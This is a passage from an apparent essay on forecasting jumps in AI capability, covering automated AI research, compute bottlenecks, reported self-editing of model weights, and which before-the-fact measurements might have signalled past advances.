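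The same result bears on whether AI systems that do AI research would find such changes faster. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of progress speeds up the next. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI argues that if most gains come from a few methods that help only at large scale, extra researchers will soon be waiting for computing power to test their ideas. It calls the evidence for this bottleneck shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways around it.

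The bottleneck would matter much less for changes like chain-of-thought prompting, which anyone could test on an existing model in an afternoon. AI systems that do research would probably speed up the search for these changes the most. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes an early example. In work by Takehi, Khattab and colleagues at MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's parameters and raised its score on the MATH-500 competition problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The low starting score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained on one problem. In a separate preprint, a model with 27 billion parameters edited itself, improving its score at best from 57.2% to 63.8%. The three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

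### Signs that would have given warning

Precursors are easy to find afterwards. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that after any fast takeoff, people would identify earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces o1 and R1 back through four years of public work, but with the outcome already known. A useful warning sign has to be something people could have measured before the jump.

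For three of the four changes, people could have compared how a model did with and without help beforehand. Before instruction tuning, a small GPT-3 model judged film reviews far better with examples than without, and tuning later closed most of that gap. Before chain-of-thought prompting, anyone could have tested the AI Dungeon players' trick on a few hundred arithmetic problems. Before reasoning models, AlphaCode had shown that a model could do much better with many attempts than with a few, the kind of gap that reinforcement learning later narrowed.

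Such gaps show that a model has a latent ability, but not who will find the method to release it or when. They also don't reveal abilities that training adds from nothing, as it did with the Manufactoria puzzles. They would have given no warning of GPT-3, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The best available sign was how much examples in the prompt helped GPT-2 at each of its four sizes. If that benefit had grown with size, it would have suggested that larger models would learn more from a prompt, though not how many kinds of task they would learn.

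The corresponding measurement for continual learning is how much better a model does on its hundredth task of a kind than on its first, and how much of its earlier ability it has lost by then. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes learning stored in the model's parameters from learning stored in the software around it, and a forecaster should track the two separately. Better notes in the surrounding software would probably bring a series of modest gains. If learning stored in the parameters began to help with unrelated tasks, and the effect grew with each new model, that would be the earliest public sign of a larger jump.
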